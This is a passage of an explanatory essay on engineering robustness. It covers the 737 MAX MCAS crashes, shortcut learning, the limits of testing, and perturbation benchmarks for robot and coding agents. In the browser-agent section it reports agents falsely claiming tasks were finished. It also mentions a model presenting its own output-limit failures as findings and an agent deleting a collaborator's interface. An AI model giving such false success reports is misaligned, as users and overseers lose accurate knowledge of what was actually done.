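The official report by Indonesia's KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), traces the first crash to a replacement vane that a repair workshop had most likely miscalibrated. Engineers fitted it to the left side of a Lion Air MAX on 28 October 2018, and it read about 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew used a pair of switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They then trimmed with a hand wheel and landed safely in Jakarta. They didn't mention in the log that they had used the switches, or that the captain's control column had been shaking to warn of a stall.

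A different crew took the aircraft out the next morning as flight 610:

1. As the nose lifted, the captain's column began to shake. The two pilots' displays soon showed different speeds and altitudes.
2. The crew raised the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed it back up and had the flaps lowered again.
3. The flaps later came up a second time. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times and the captain countered it each time, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed.
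4. The captain handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and within a minute the stabiliser had moved almost to its nose-down limit. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing's analysis of mistaken MCAS activation assumed that a crew would respond correctly within 3 seconds, by pulling on the column and then trimming away the force. Both Lion Air crews pulled back promptly, but they did not consistently trim enough. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the electric trim from lowering the nose. Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was active, so pulling back no longer stopped the trim. Neither crew could have looked up MCAS, because the manuals left it out.

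The assumption about pilots also determined how reliable the sensor vane had to be. Boeing classed a mistaken activation as "major", which allowed a failure rate of up to one in 100,000 flight hours. The next category, "hazardous", allowed one in 10 million. KNKT estimated that a vane failed about once in a million hours, which met the first limit but not the second. Older 737s had a better record, with 25 false stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. Both figures measure how often a vane fails, but the category depended on how the crew would respond, which Boeing had misjudged.

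### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded crews of the procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which includes using the cutoff switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019 and still lost control. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes the sequence of events.

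Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading jumped to 74.5°, while the right never went above 15.3°. The autopilot acted on the error first. The false angle had produced a false minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards it. It disconnected after 32 seconds. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the first officer suggested using the stabilizer trim cutout switches. The switches did prevent a third MCAS command from moving the stabilizer.

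By then the stabiliser had moved from 5.6 units to 2.3, which was badly out of position, and the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand but couldn't, because, Dekker and Woods explain, the air was pressing too hard on the tail at that speed. After two and a half minutes, the crew turned the electric power back on, which also gave MCAS control of the stabiliser again. They briefly trimmed up twice. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time. The recordings end 23 seconds after that, and all 157 people on board died.

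Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian report named MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023), the American accident investigator, objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The objection has some merit, because the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, which made the hand wheel harder to turn.

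But the bad reading affected the engines too. It made the left and right speed readings disagree, so the flight computer stopped sending valid commands to the system that controls engine power, and the crew got no explicit alert. The pilots might have saved the aircraft by reducing power themselves, but they would have had to think of it while the bad reading from that one vane was making the column shake, the displays disagree and the nose repeatedly drop.

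### One bad sensor or a general problem

Boeing's changes to MCAS, described in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, address the immediate faults. The software now compares the readings from both vanes and acts only if they agree. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Comparing the vanes helps only if they don't fail in the same way, and ice could freeze both at the same angle. The limits on what MCAS can do are probably the better protection, because they work whatever causes the error.

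Dekker and Woods object to treating such accidents as isolated design mistakes. They call automation "strong" when it has a lot of authority and "silent" when the people in charge can't easily see what it is doing, and they expect any such system to misbehave eventually, because its model will sometimes be wrong. A 2009 crash supports their view. A Turkish Airlines 737 was approaching Amsterdam with an altimeter that gave its height as −8 feet when it was at almost 2,000 feet. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would for touchdown, while the autopilot, using a different altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft stalled and nine people died. Woltjer lists this accident with Air France 447 and both MAX crashes as evidence that long-known problems persist.

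*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, and draws lessons from it for AI agents. Rayo and colleagues found that connections between automated systems can spread a failure that would otherwise stay isolated. They also found that one system can hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is harder for the crew to recover. The cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can show how an error spreads but not how often automation misbehaves.

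### Shortcuts

MCAS was built on the assumption that a high sensor reading meant the nose was high, and an engineer could have found that assumption in the specification. Neural networks also depend on assumptions, but these form during training and nobody writes them down.

Suppose a hospital trains its delivery robot to stop at wet floors, using photographs in which half the floors are wet. The robot can identify a wet floor by its reflections or by the yellow signs that cleaners put out. In the photographs, it would be right 98% of the time using the signs and 95% using reflections, so it learns to rely on the signs. It then goes to work near the main entrance, where rain blows in and nobody puts out signs, so it treats every floor as dry. If half the floors there are wet, it is right 50% of the time, although it would still have been right 95% of the time using reflections.

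Geirhos and colleagues named this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In a well-known medical example, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in the others, so knowing the source helped predict the diagnosis, but not for patients from new hospitals.

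A related problem arises when the clues are equally good. If signs and reflections are both right 98% of the time, the clue the network learns to use may depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights. Ten copies of the robot could all score 98% on new photographs from the same corridors, but at the entrance some would score 98% and others 50%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. They trained copies of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test but differed much more on distorted images. Copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease differed in the same way on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

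More photographs of the same corridors would not solve either problem. Photographs of wet floors without signs would help with both, but only if somebody thinks to take them.

Later work has found shortcuts in much larger models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can associate a sentence pattern with a subject. For example, a model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but no meaning. In robotics, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) attributes shortcuts to low variety within each collection of recordings and large differences between collections. If one laboratory always films drawers against a white wall and another always films cups against a grey one, the network can identify the task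 from the wall alone. Adding a third laboratory with its own wall and task enlarges the dataset but leaves the shortcut in place. The robots that ignored instructions about the fridge and the microwave had a similar problem, since the scene alone had been enough to predict the action.

### How an average hides a cliff

A shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time if the conditions that expose it are rare. Suppose ordinary conditions make up 99% of a robot's work and it fails 0.1% of the time in them, while in the other 1% it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is

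0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%.

Rare conditions account for 0.5 percentage points of the 0.6% average failure rate, or 83% of the failures. A robot that fails 0.6% of the time in all conditions has the same average but no sharp drop in performance, so the average alone doesn't show whether a robot's performance collapses in rare conditions.

The difference matters when something changes:

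| Change to the first robot | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.60% |
| half as many failures in ordinary conditions | 0.55% |
| half as many failures in rare conditions | 0.35% |
| rare conditions become 10% of the work | 5.09% |

Developers will have plenty of data for improving the robot's performance in ordinary conditions, but those improvements will have very little effect on the total number of failures. Moving the robot unchanged to a wetter city, where the rare conditions are more common, could make it fail more than eight times as often.

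Failures in rare conditions also tend to happen at the same time. If a flood catches 200 of these robots, about 100 of them will fail on the same morning. If failures were spread evenly at 0.6%, only about one would fail. A company with two technicians on call could handle one failure but not 100.

A short test may miss the collapse in performance. In 100 randomly chosen runs, there is a 37% chance that none takes place in the rare conditions, in which case the tester would see a robot that almost never fails.

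### What testing can establish

Testers can look for rare conditions deliberately, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether the floor is wet, can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Testing every combination at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years. Ten more conditions would raise that to about 2,000 years.

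Engineers reduce the number of combinations they test by assuming that most failures need only one or two conditions at once. For 20 yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen tests cover every possible pair of settings. The assumption is often reasonable, but MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake only when three conditions were met: the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a reading was false. For a crash to follow, the crew also had to trim too little. More tests can cover combinations of three or four conditions, but only conditions that someone has listed. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests had never included an MCAS activation that moved the stabiliser the full 2.5°.

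Random trials avoid the need for a list, and they allow a statistical claim. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails in 0.3% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n.

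Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate through testing. Showing that something fails less than once in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. At the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis for the most serious failures, and that analysis depends on assumptions, such as pilots responding within 3 seconds.

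The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The robot with the cliff has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials in ordinary conditions without a failure. If it does, the tester will correctly calculate a limit of 0.3% on its failure rate in those conditions, but its true failure rate in use will be twice that.

### Robust yet fragile

Machines can fail in unforeseen conditions because nobody prepared them for those conditions. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) makes the stronger claim that preparing a machine for some disturbances can make it more vulnerable to others.

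Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. Calling a car "robust" therefore means little until someone says which property and which disturbances. They argue that most of the complexity in advanced machines is there to provide robustness, largely through automatic control, and that the control systems then become the main source of new fragility.

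MCAS fits this description well. Boeing added it to protect against pitching up too far, but it made the aircraft vulnerable to a faulty vane. Alderson and Doyle's own example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. A software error crashed a computer, and control switched to a backup that had already crashed for the same reason. The backup protected the rocket against a broken computer but not against an error in the code both computers shared. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no purpose at that stage of the flight.

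In control theory, the trade-off can be a mathematical law. Take a drone that uses feedback to hold its position in gusty wind. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the feedback multiplies the effect of gusts that vary at frequency ω, so that 0.5 means it halves them and 2 means it doubles them. For many simple systems that are stable without feedback, Bode's integral formula requires that

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

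Reducing the effect of disturbances at some frequencies amplifies it at others. If designers halve the effect of slow gusts over a band 2 units wide, the total reduction, measured as the logarithm of the factor times the width of the band, is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. They could balance this by multiplying the effect of faster gusts by 4 over a band 1 unit wide, or by 1.41 over a band 4 units wide. A wider band needs less amplification at each frequency, but real motors and sensors respond only so fast, which limits the available width. The trade-off is worse for a machine that would fall over without control, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, because the total amplification on this measure has to exceed the total reduction.

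If the designers know that most gusts are slow, they are right to tune the drone for slow gusts. But the tuned drone does worse than an untuned one in the choppy air behind a building. The drone is more fragile than if the designers had merely neglected choppy air, because the tuning itself made it worse there.

It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond control theory. Bode's formula applies to linear feedback, and no equivalent law requires a robot trained to handle rain to get worse at handling dust. Training on both may well help with each. Alderson and Doyle acknowledge that the known limits come from separate theories with different assumptions, and that much work remains to unify them. Outside those theories, their claim is best treated as a reason to check what each new protection could do if it went wrong.

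Their example of good design, the Boeing 777, also needs an update. By 2010 it had flown for over a decade without a fatality, but in 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 hit a sea wall at San Francisco and three passengers died. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, but it was in a mode that left the engines at idle. The 777 still has a very good record, but this crash was another case of the control systems becoming a source of fragility.

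### Doyle's catch

Alderson and Doyle observed that simulation and rapid prototyping make it relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions. A successful demonstration therefore doesn't show whether a system is robust enough to work in the real world, a problem Woods named Doyle's catch in 2016.

Getting a machine to work in ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity it will eventually need. The rest handles variation in its surroundings and in its own parts. A team whose robot can fold shirts on a clean table may therefore be much less than halfway to a product, even if the robot looks nearly finished.

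Even without idealised conditions, a demonstration is a small sample. If a robot folds 20 shirts in a row without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 14%. The true rate may be much lower, but 20 shirts are too few to show whether a laundry that handles 1,000 a day should expect 140 daily failures or one. The limit also assumes that the 20 shirts were typical of the laundry's. It doesn't apply if the presenters chose the shirts, the lighting and the best of several recordings.

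Simulation is often the only safe way to test how a machine responds to a failing sensor or a child running into the road. But if the people who build the simulation include only the difficulties the machine was designed to handle, it doesn't test how the machine performs outside those conditions. To address this, someone outside the team could choose some of the conditions without telling the developers in advance.

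### Expert systems and common sense

The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, were an early example of this gap. They were modeled partly on MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. In a blind evaluation of ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best human prescriber.

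In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that the medical program MYCIN, if told about a patient with cholera, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but did not represent what happens to a patient over time. The same year, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form that programs could use. His favourite illustration of the need for such knowledge was a skin-disease program that, given the details of a rusty car, diagnosed measles.

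McCarthy and Lenat both attributed brittleness to a lack of common sense, and that explanation still holds for some machines. MCAS had no knowledge of aircraft beyond its few inputs, so it could not reject an angle-of-attack vane reading that rose by about 60° in under a second. On the Ethiopian flight, however, a simple check on how fast the reading changed, or a comparison with the other vane, would have been enough to reject it without general knowledge.

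Missing common sense is a much weaker explanation for failures in the language models of 2026. These models can explain that cholera kills by dehydration and that cars don't catch measles. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly had the knowledge that a cut-off answer is not evidence of a model's ability, but it failed to use that knowledge when it reported failures caused by its own output limit as a finding. A shortcut can also leave knowledge unused, if a familiar pattern produces an answer before anything prompts the model to check it.

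Robots can also have the right plan and be unable to carry it out. The humanoid robot Apollo was far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in. The difference probably comes from the touch and control needed to line up the thread, rather than from a lack of information about how light bulbs work.

Developers can separate these explanations by describing in words a situation where the machine failed and asking the model what the machine should have done. If the model can't answer, it lacks the knowledge, and teaching it more may help. If it answers correctly, the developers should look at what the machine could sense, what prompted it to act and how well it could carry out the movement.

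## How much robots and language models lose when conditions are altered

A machine's average success rate can be high even if it fails badly in rare conditions, so researchers have begun to alter conditions on purpose. In a perturbation test, they take a task that a machine already does well, change one thing about it and measure success again. If a robot puts a bowl on a plate in 95% of attempts, but in only 60% after somebody moves its camera, then moving the camera lowered its success rate by 35 percentage points.

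### Holding the task fixed

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a robot's task as

T = (l, e, G), where e = (W, O, R₀).

The instruction is l, and G is the rule for deciding whether the robot has succeeded. The environment e consists of the visual surroundings W, the objects O and their starting positions R₀. Repainting the wall, recolouring the bowl, sliding it across the table or rewording the instruction changes one component but not the task. Asking for the cup instead of the bowl changes G, and so changes the task. A robot that fails after the wall changes colour lacks robustness, and one that can't fetch the cup lacks task flexibility, so a single average over both tests would measure neither property.

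It also helps to compare each case before and after the change. If successes fall from 90 in 100 to 70, the robot may have lost 20 tasks, or lost 30 and gained 10. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) therefore counts all four possible outcomes for each pair of runs. Some losses are due to chance. A robot with a 90% chance of success on every task will fail about 9 of the 90 tasks it first completed when it tries them again, even if conditions stay the same.

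### Reaching for where the bottle used to be

LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, became the standard benchmark for vision-language-action models after its release in 2023. A full run takes 2,000 attempts, 50 at each of 40 tasks. By 2025 the leading models succeeded more than 90% of the time. But they were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, with the same instructions, objects and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions changed, and only slightly, so a model could score well by repeating movements from its training.

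Zhou and colleagues made larger changes and tested three models, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Success rates for all three nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly, in some cases to 0%. The best result after objects moved was π0.5's 38% on one group of tasks, where the other two scored zero. When the researchers moved an object progressively further from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 collapsed beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 at about 0.4.

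The robots' movements suggest why performance drops when conditions are altered. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the model grasped the air where it usually stood. The model still fetched the dressing when they typed "xxx" instead of an instruction. Another model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do both in sequence.

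Some of these scenes, such as the one with the missing bottle, have no right answer for a robot that can't decline an instruction. Moving the object is a fairer test, because the object is in plain view and a person would just reach a little further. Zhou and colleagues' findings on instruction wording are also hard to follow. Their introduction reports severe sensitivity to paraphrase, but their results describe apparent stability when the instruction changes, which they attribute to overfitting.

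### Seven factors, one at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, introduced a finer-grained test. Each of its 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks changes one of seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, or the layout of the objects.

OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 97.1% of the time in unaltered scenes. Its success rate was 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting, but it fell to 59.7% when the camera was moved and 37.2% when the robot started in a different pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% in unaltered scenes to 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a different starting pose.

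This ranking of the factors applies only to the sizes of change the testers chose. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some moved the camera to twice its usual distance, or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. Repainting a wall can't be measured on an equivalent scale, so the results don't show that camera position matters more than wall color in general.

Part of a robot's robustness comes from its hardware. When researchers moved the main camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with only 16.8% for a version without one. When they blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

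Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell sharply only on the long tasks. When they changed the target in the instruction, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original target. Physical Intelligence's developers found a similar fault in the models before π0.7. A robot can therefore score well on reworded instructions either because it understands many phrasings or because it ignores the instruction, and researchers can distinguish the two only by testing it with a blank or changed instruction.

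Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and consistently found lower success than the separate results would predict if the effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves a robot with 60% of its normal success and another leaves 50%, independent effects would leave 30% when both happen together. A real kitchen differs from the training scenes in many ways at once, so scores for single changes probably overestimate how well a robot would do there.

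### LIBERO-Plus a year later

By October 2026 some models were losing much less. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ABot-M0 that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% on the same benchmarks for a model that learns to predict future video as well as actions. The table compares these scores (%) with those of a 2025 version of OpenVLA-OFT, before and after Fei and colleagues gave it extra training on altered scenes.

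| Altered factor | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 58.4 |
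| Reported total | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 87.8 |

ΔWAM's reported total doesn't match its scores on the seven factors. The total is supposed to pool every variant, and Ma and colleagues give the number of variants for each factor, from 1,076 for backgrounds to 1,601 for image noise. Weighting ΔWAM's scores by those numbers gives 82.8%, five points below the reported total. The same calculation matches the published totals for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 to within a tenth of a point, so the weights are probably right.

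The total or at least one of the seven scores must be wrong. Either a layout score of about 91% or a camera score of about 92% would close the gap. Until somebody corrects the error, it isn't safe to conclude that ΔWAM beats π0.5, which the same paper lists at 85.7%.

Results listed for the same model can differ widely. *ΔWAM* lists overall results for π0 of 53.6% and, in a rerun, 69.4%. Most of the difference comes from the camera and starting-pose scores, with the camera score rising from 13.8% to 61.0%. The overall gap of almost 16 points is a reason to be careful about small differences between models.

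### What each model had practised

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT extra training on more than 20,000 successful recordings from scenes altered with the same automated process as the benchmark's. This raised its total score by nearly 12 points, and about half of the gain came from better performance under camera changes. Training on the kinds of change used in a test can therefore produce a gain almost as large as the gap between the original OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0. The extra training helped little with changes to the starting pose, where the model still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

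Training on varied scenes can greatly improve performance even in undisturbed ones. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) report results on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, where their model's success rate in ordinary scenes rose from 50.3% to 88.2% when they added recordings from randomised scenes to its training. The extra recordings also enlarged the training set, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Either way, comparing two models on RoboTwin would be nearly meaningless without checking which recordings each was trained on.

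Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes without further training, so its 80% score can't come from practice on those scenes. They tried each variant only once, with one trained copy of the model, so another copy might score a little differently.

ΔWAM was fine-tuned on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's original recordings or the altered ones that came with LIBERO-Plus. Its camera score suggests the originals, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 93% on camera changes after training on altered scenes, while ΔWAM scored only 61%. But ΔWAM had other advantages, having started from a network trained on general video and then learned from 100 hours of video of other robots.

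The best evidence that a model can improve without rehearsal comes from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares pairs of models with the same architecture and training recordings. In one pair, the first model had to generate an image of the near future during training, while the second had to predict only a compact description of that image. On a fixed sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants, the first scored 65.3% and the second 80.0%, a difference that the recordings can't explain.

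Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it. The seven factors have been public since October 2025, so a team can try several designs and keep the one that copes best with them. A good score would then not count as Chollet's developer-aware generalisation, because the developers had seen altered scenes even though the robot had not. Training aimed at the benchmark could explain a gain of about 12 points where it was used, but it doesn't explain ABot-M0's score. It is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to an eighth factor.

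### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently language models get easy questions right. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

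The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one right answer in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer every question but did not do so reliably.

The stricter standard requires 16 correct answers per family. If each answer had a separate 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only

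0.97¹⁶ = 0.61, or 61% of families.

The leading models did far better than that, so their mistakes cluster in a minority of families. Users can tolerate clustered mistakes more easily than scattered ones if they know which families are affected. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than ABot-M0's drop from 97% to 80%, but the two aren't comparable because LIBERO-Plus counts each altered attempt separately, while the exam requires 16 successes together. A robot with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed 16 times in a row less than 3% of the time. It would do better if its failures also clustered, but it would still be unreliable.

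The exam's questions are also a biased sample of easy questions. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. This is a good way to find weak spots, but the scores don't show how often a model will fail on the easy questions people ask it every day.

### When the tools change halfway

Software agents work for longer than it takes to answer a question, so their surroundings can change before they finish. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested 17 coding agents on such changes:

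1. The agent starts on a programming task in the usual way.
2. Partway through, the test software saves the agent's files, tools and history, and makes two copies.
3. In one copy the agent carries on undisturbed. In the other something changes, such as a colleague's edit to the code or a new format for a tool's commands. The agent can always still finish the job.

Every system did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra completed 67.4% of the undisturbed continuations but only 24.8% of the altered ones. Of the cases it completed undisturbed, it completed only 30% when conditions were altered. Some of the other 70% might have failed without any change, because two undisturbed continuations can also have different outcomes. But even if Astra's success were pure chance at 67%, a second undisturbed attempt would have succeeded in about 67% of the cases it had already completed, so the changes caused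 most of the failures.

Some of the drop comes from stricter marking, because an altered task can carry extra requirements. In one case, a collaborator added an interface to the code while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent used the interface for a while, then deleted it. The program still passed all 39 original tests, but Huang and colleagues counted the run as a failure.

The losses depended heavily on what changed. When the change came indirectly from a collaborator, Astra succeeded in both continuations 57% of the time. When a tool or login session changed, or when earlier evidence went out of date, none of the 17 systems ever succeeded in both. Each of those two categories had ten scenarios, with the change arriving at nine different points, for a total of 1,530 pairs of runs per category across the 17 systems. Such a uniform result could also mean that the checks are unreasonably strict.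 Giving the same scenarios to experienced programmers would help determine whether they are.

Simpler tool changes are easier to fix. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) looks at renamed fields, outdated examples and irrelevant extra tools. Without retraining, adding a small repair program raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 71.7% to 81.3% on one test and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Of the 67 calls that the model got right before the changes and wrong afterwards, a format checker could detect 65. The checker would not catch an outdated test result, because an old result can still be correctly formatted.

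In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered 519 website tasks, for instance by making a page display "Saved" when the server had saved nothing. Six agents, all built on models older than Astra, lost 22.9 points on average. Human participants, who tried 140 of the tasks, also lost 10.0 points on their first attempt. In three-quarters of the agents' failures, the agent reported that it had finished although a required change was missing. A false report of success leaves the user to discover the problem later, whereas an error would have alerted them.

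Narrow training can make web agents more sensitive to change. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, with designs from different eras of the internet. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version.

### Changes that somebody thought of

Every alteration in these tests came from a list that somebody wrote. Yin and colleagues include an alteration only if it is the same every time, the agent can detect it and work around it, and it matches a known type of real failure. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but they exclude cases where the agent can't tell what is wrong, the task is impossible, or the type of failure is new. Stopping may be the best response in such cases, but it earns no credit in a test where every task has a solution.

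Adding more variants of the same factors doesn't show how a robot handles conditions the benchmark leaves out. LIBERO-Plus measures the effects of seven factors quite precisely with its 10,030 variants, but none of them includes a greasy bowl, a jammed drawer or a child's hand in the way.

Most robot tests change the conditions before the robot moves. *LIBERO-MAX* changes them partway through the task, after the robot has made identical movements in the two runs being compared. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) makes the same change before the movement in one run and during it in another. If a robot copes with a cup that is moved at the start but not with one moved halfway through its reach, the problem is adjusting mid-movement rather than the cup's new position.

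Keeping tests secret solves part of the problem. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. Trials that altered the rules of Monopoly went further by keeping even the type of change secret, but testers can still use only changes they have thought of.

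## How a machine notices unfamiliar conditions and falls back

A machine at work has to find out for itself what has changed, whereas in a perturbation test the tester already knows. Researchers usually divide this task into detecting that something is new, characterising it (working out what changed) and accommodating it (adjusting so that the machine can still do its job). A machine that can't adjust needs a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as slowing down, switching to a more basic program or asking a person.

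*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which software had to send a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers of known range. When the launchers' range increased, the software didn't detect the change. It kept sending aircraft, and the launchers kept shooting them down.

To do better, the software would first have to detect that a missile had reached somewhere that should have been out of range. It would then have to work out whether the known launchers had a longer range than expected or there was an unknown third launcher, because each calls for a different route.

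### Unusual inputs, failed predictions and disagreement

The most direct way to detect a change is to compare new sensor readings with those from training. Combinations matter as well as single readings. Suppose a robot's wheel speed and motor current normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If x and y are the two readings, in standard deviations from their averages, a common measure of the pair's distance D from normal is

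D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose a wheel's speed and motor current normally rise and fall together. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from normal, D, is also about 1.5. If the speed is 1.5 above and the current 1.5 below, D is 6.7, because the combination is unusual even though neither reading is unusual by itself. The wheel may have lifted off the floor and be spinning freely.

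This check can work before the machine acts, but it measures how strange something is, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. A newly polished floor can look ordinary and be dangerously slippery. Chadwick and colleagues give an opposite example, in which a missile flies 51 km but the software's model has a maximum of 50. The flight is technically novel but probably makes no difference, so researchers would call it a nuisance novelty.

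Failed predictions can reveal the polished floor. The software predicts where the robot will stop, compares that with where it does stop, and keeps a running total S of the errors:

S_new = max(0, S_old + e − 0.5)

Here e is the latest overshoot in standard deviations, and the software raises an alarm when S reaches 4. If the robot overshoots by one standard deviation every time, no single error is unusual, but the total grows by 0.5 per stop and sets off the alarm at the eighth. On a normal floor the total keeps dropping back towards zero. This delay before the alarm is acceptable near a wall but much less so near a staircase.

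Developers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting points and watch for disagreement. Training pushes the copies towards the same answers only on familiar inputs, so they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example of ten robots that learned to spot wet floors, some copies relied on yellow warning signs and others on reflections. A robot running all ten copies could slow down when they disagreed about a wet entrance with no signs. But if signs had been the slightly better clue in training, all ten copies might have learned to rely on them and would classify the wet floor as dry. Running ten copies also takes about ten times as much computing as running one.

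### A program that watches the program

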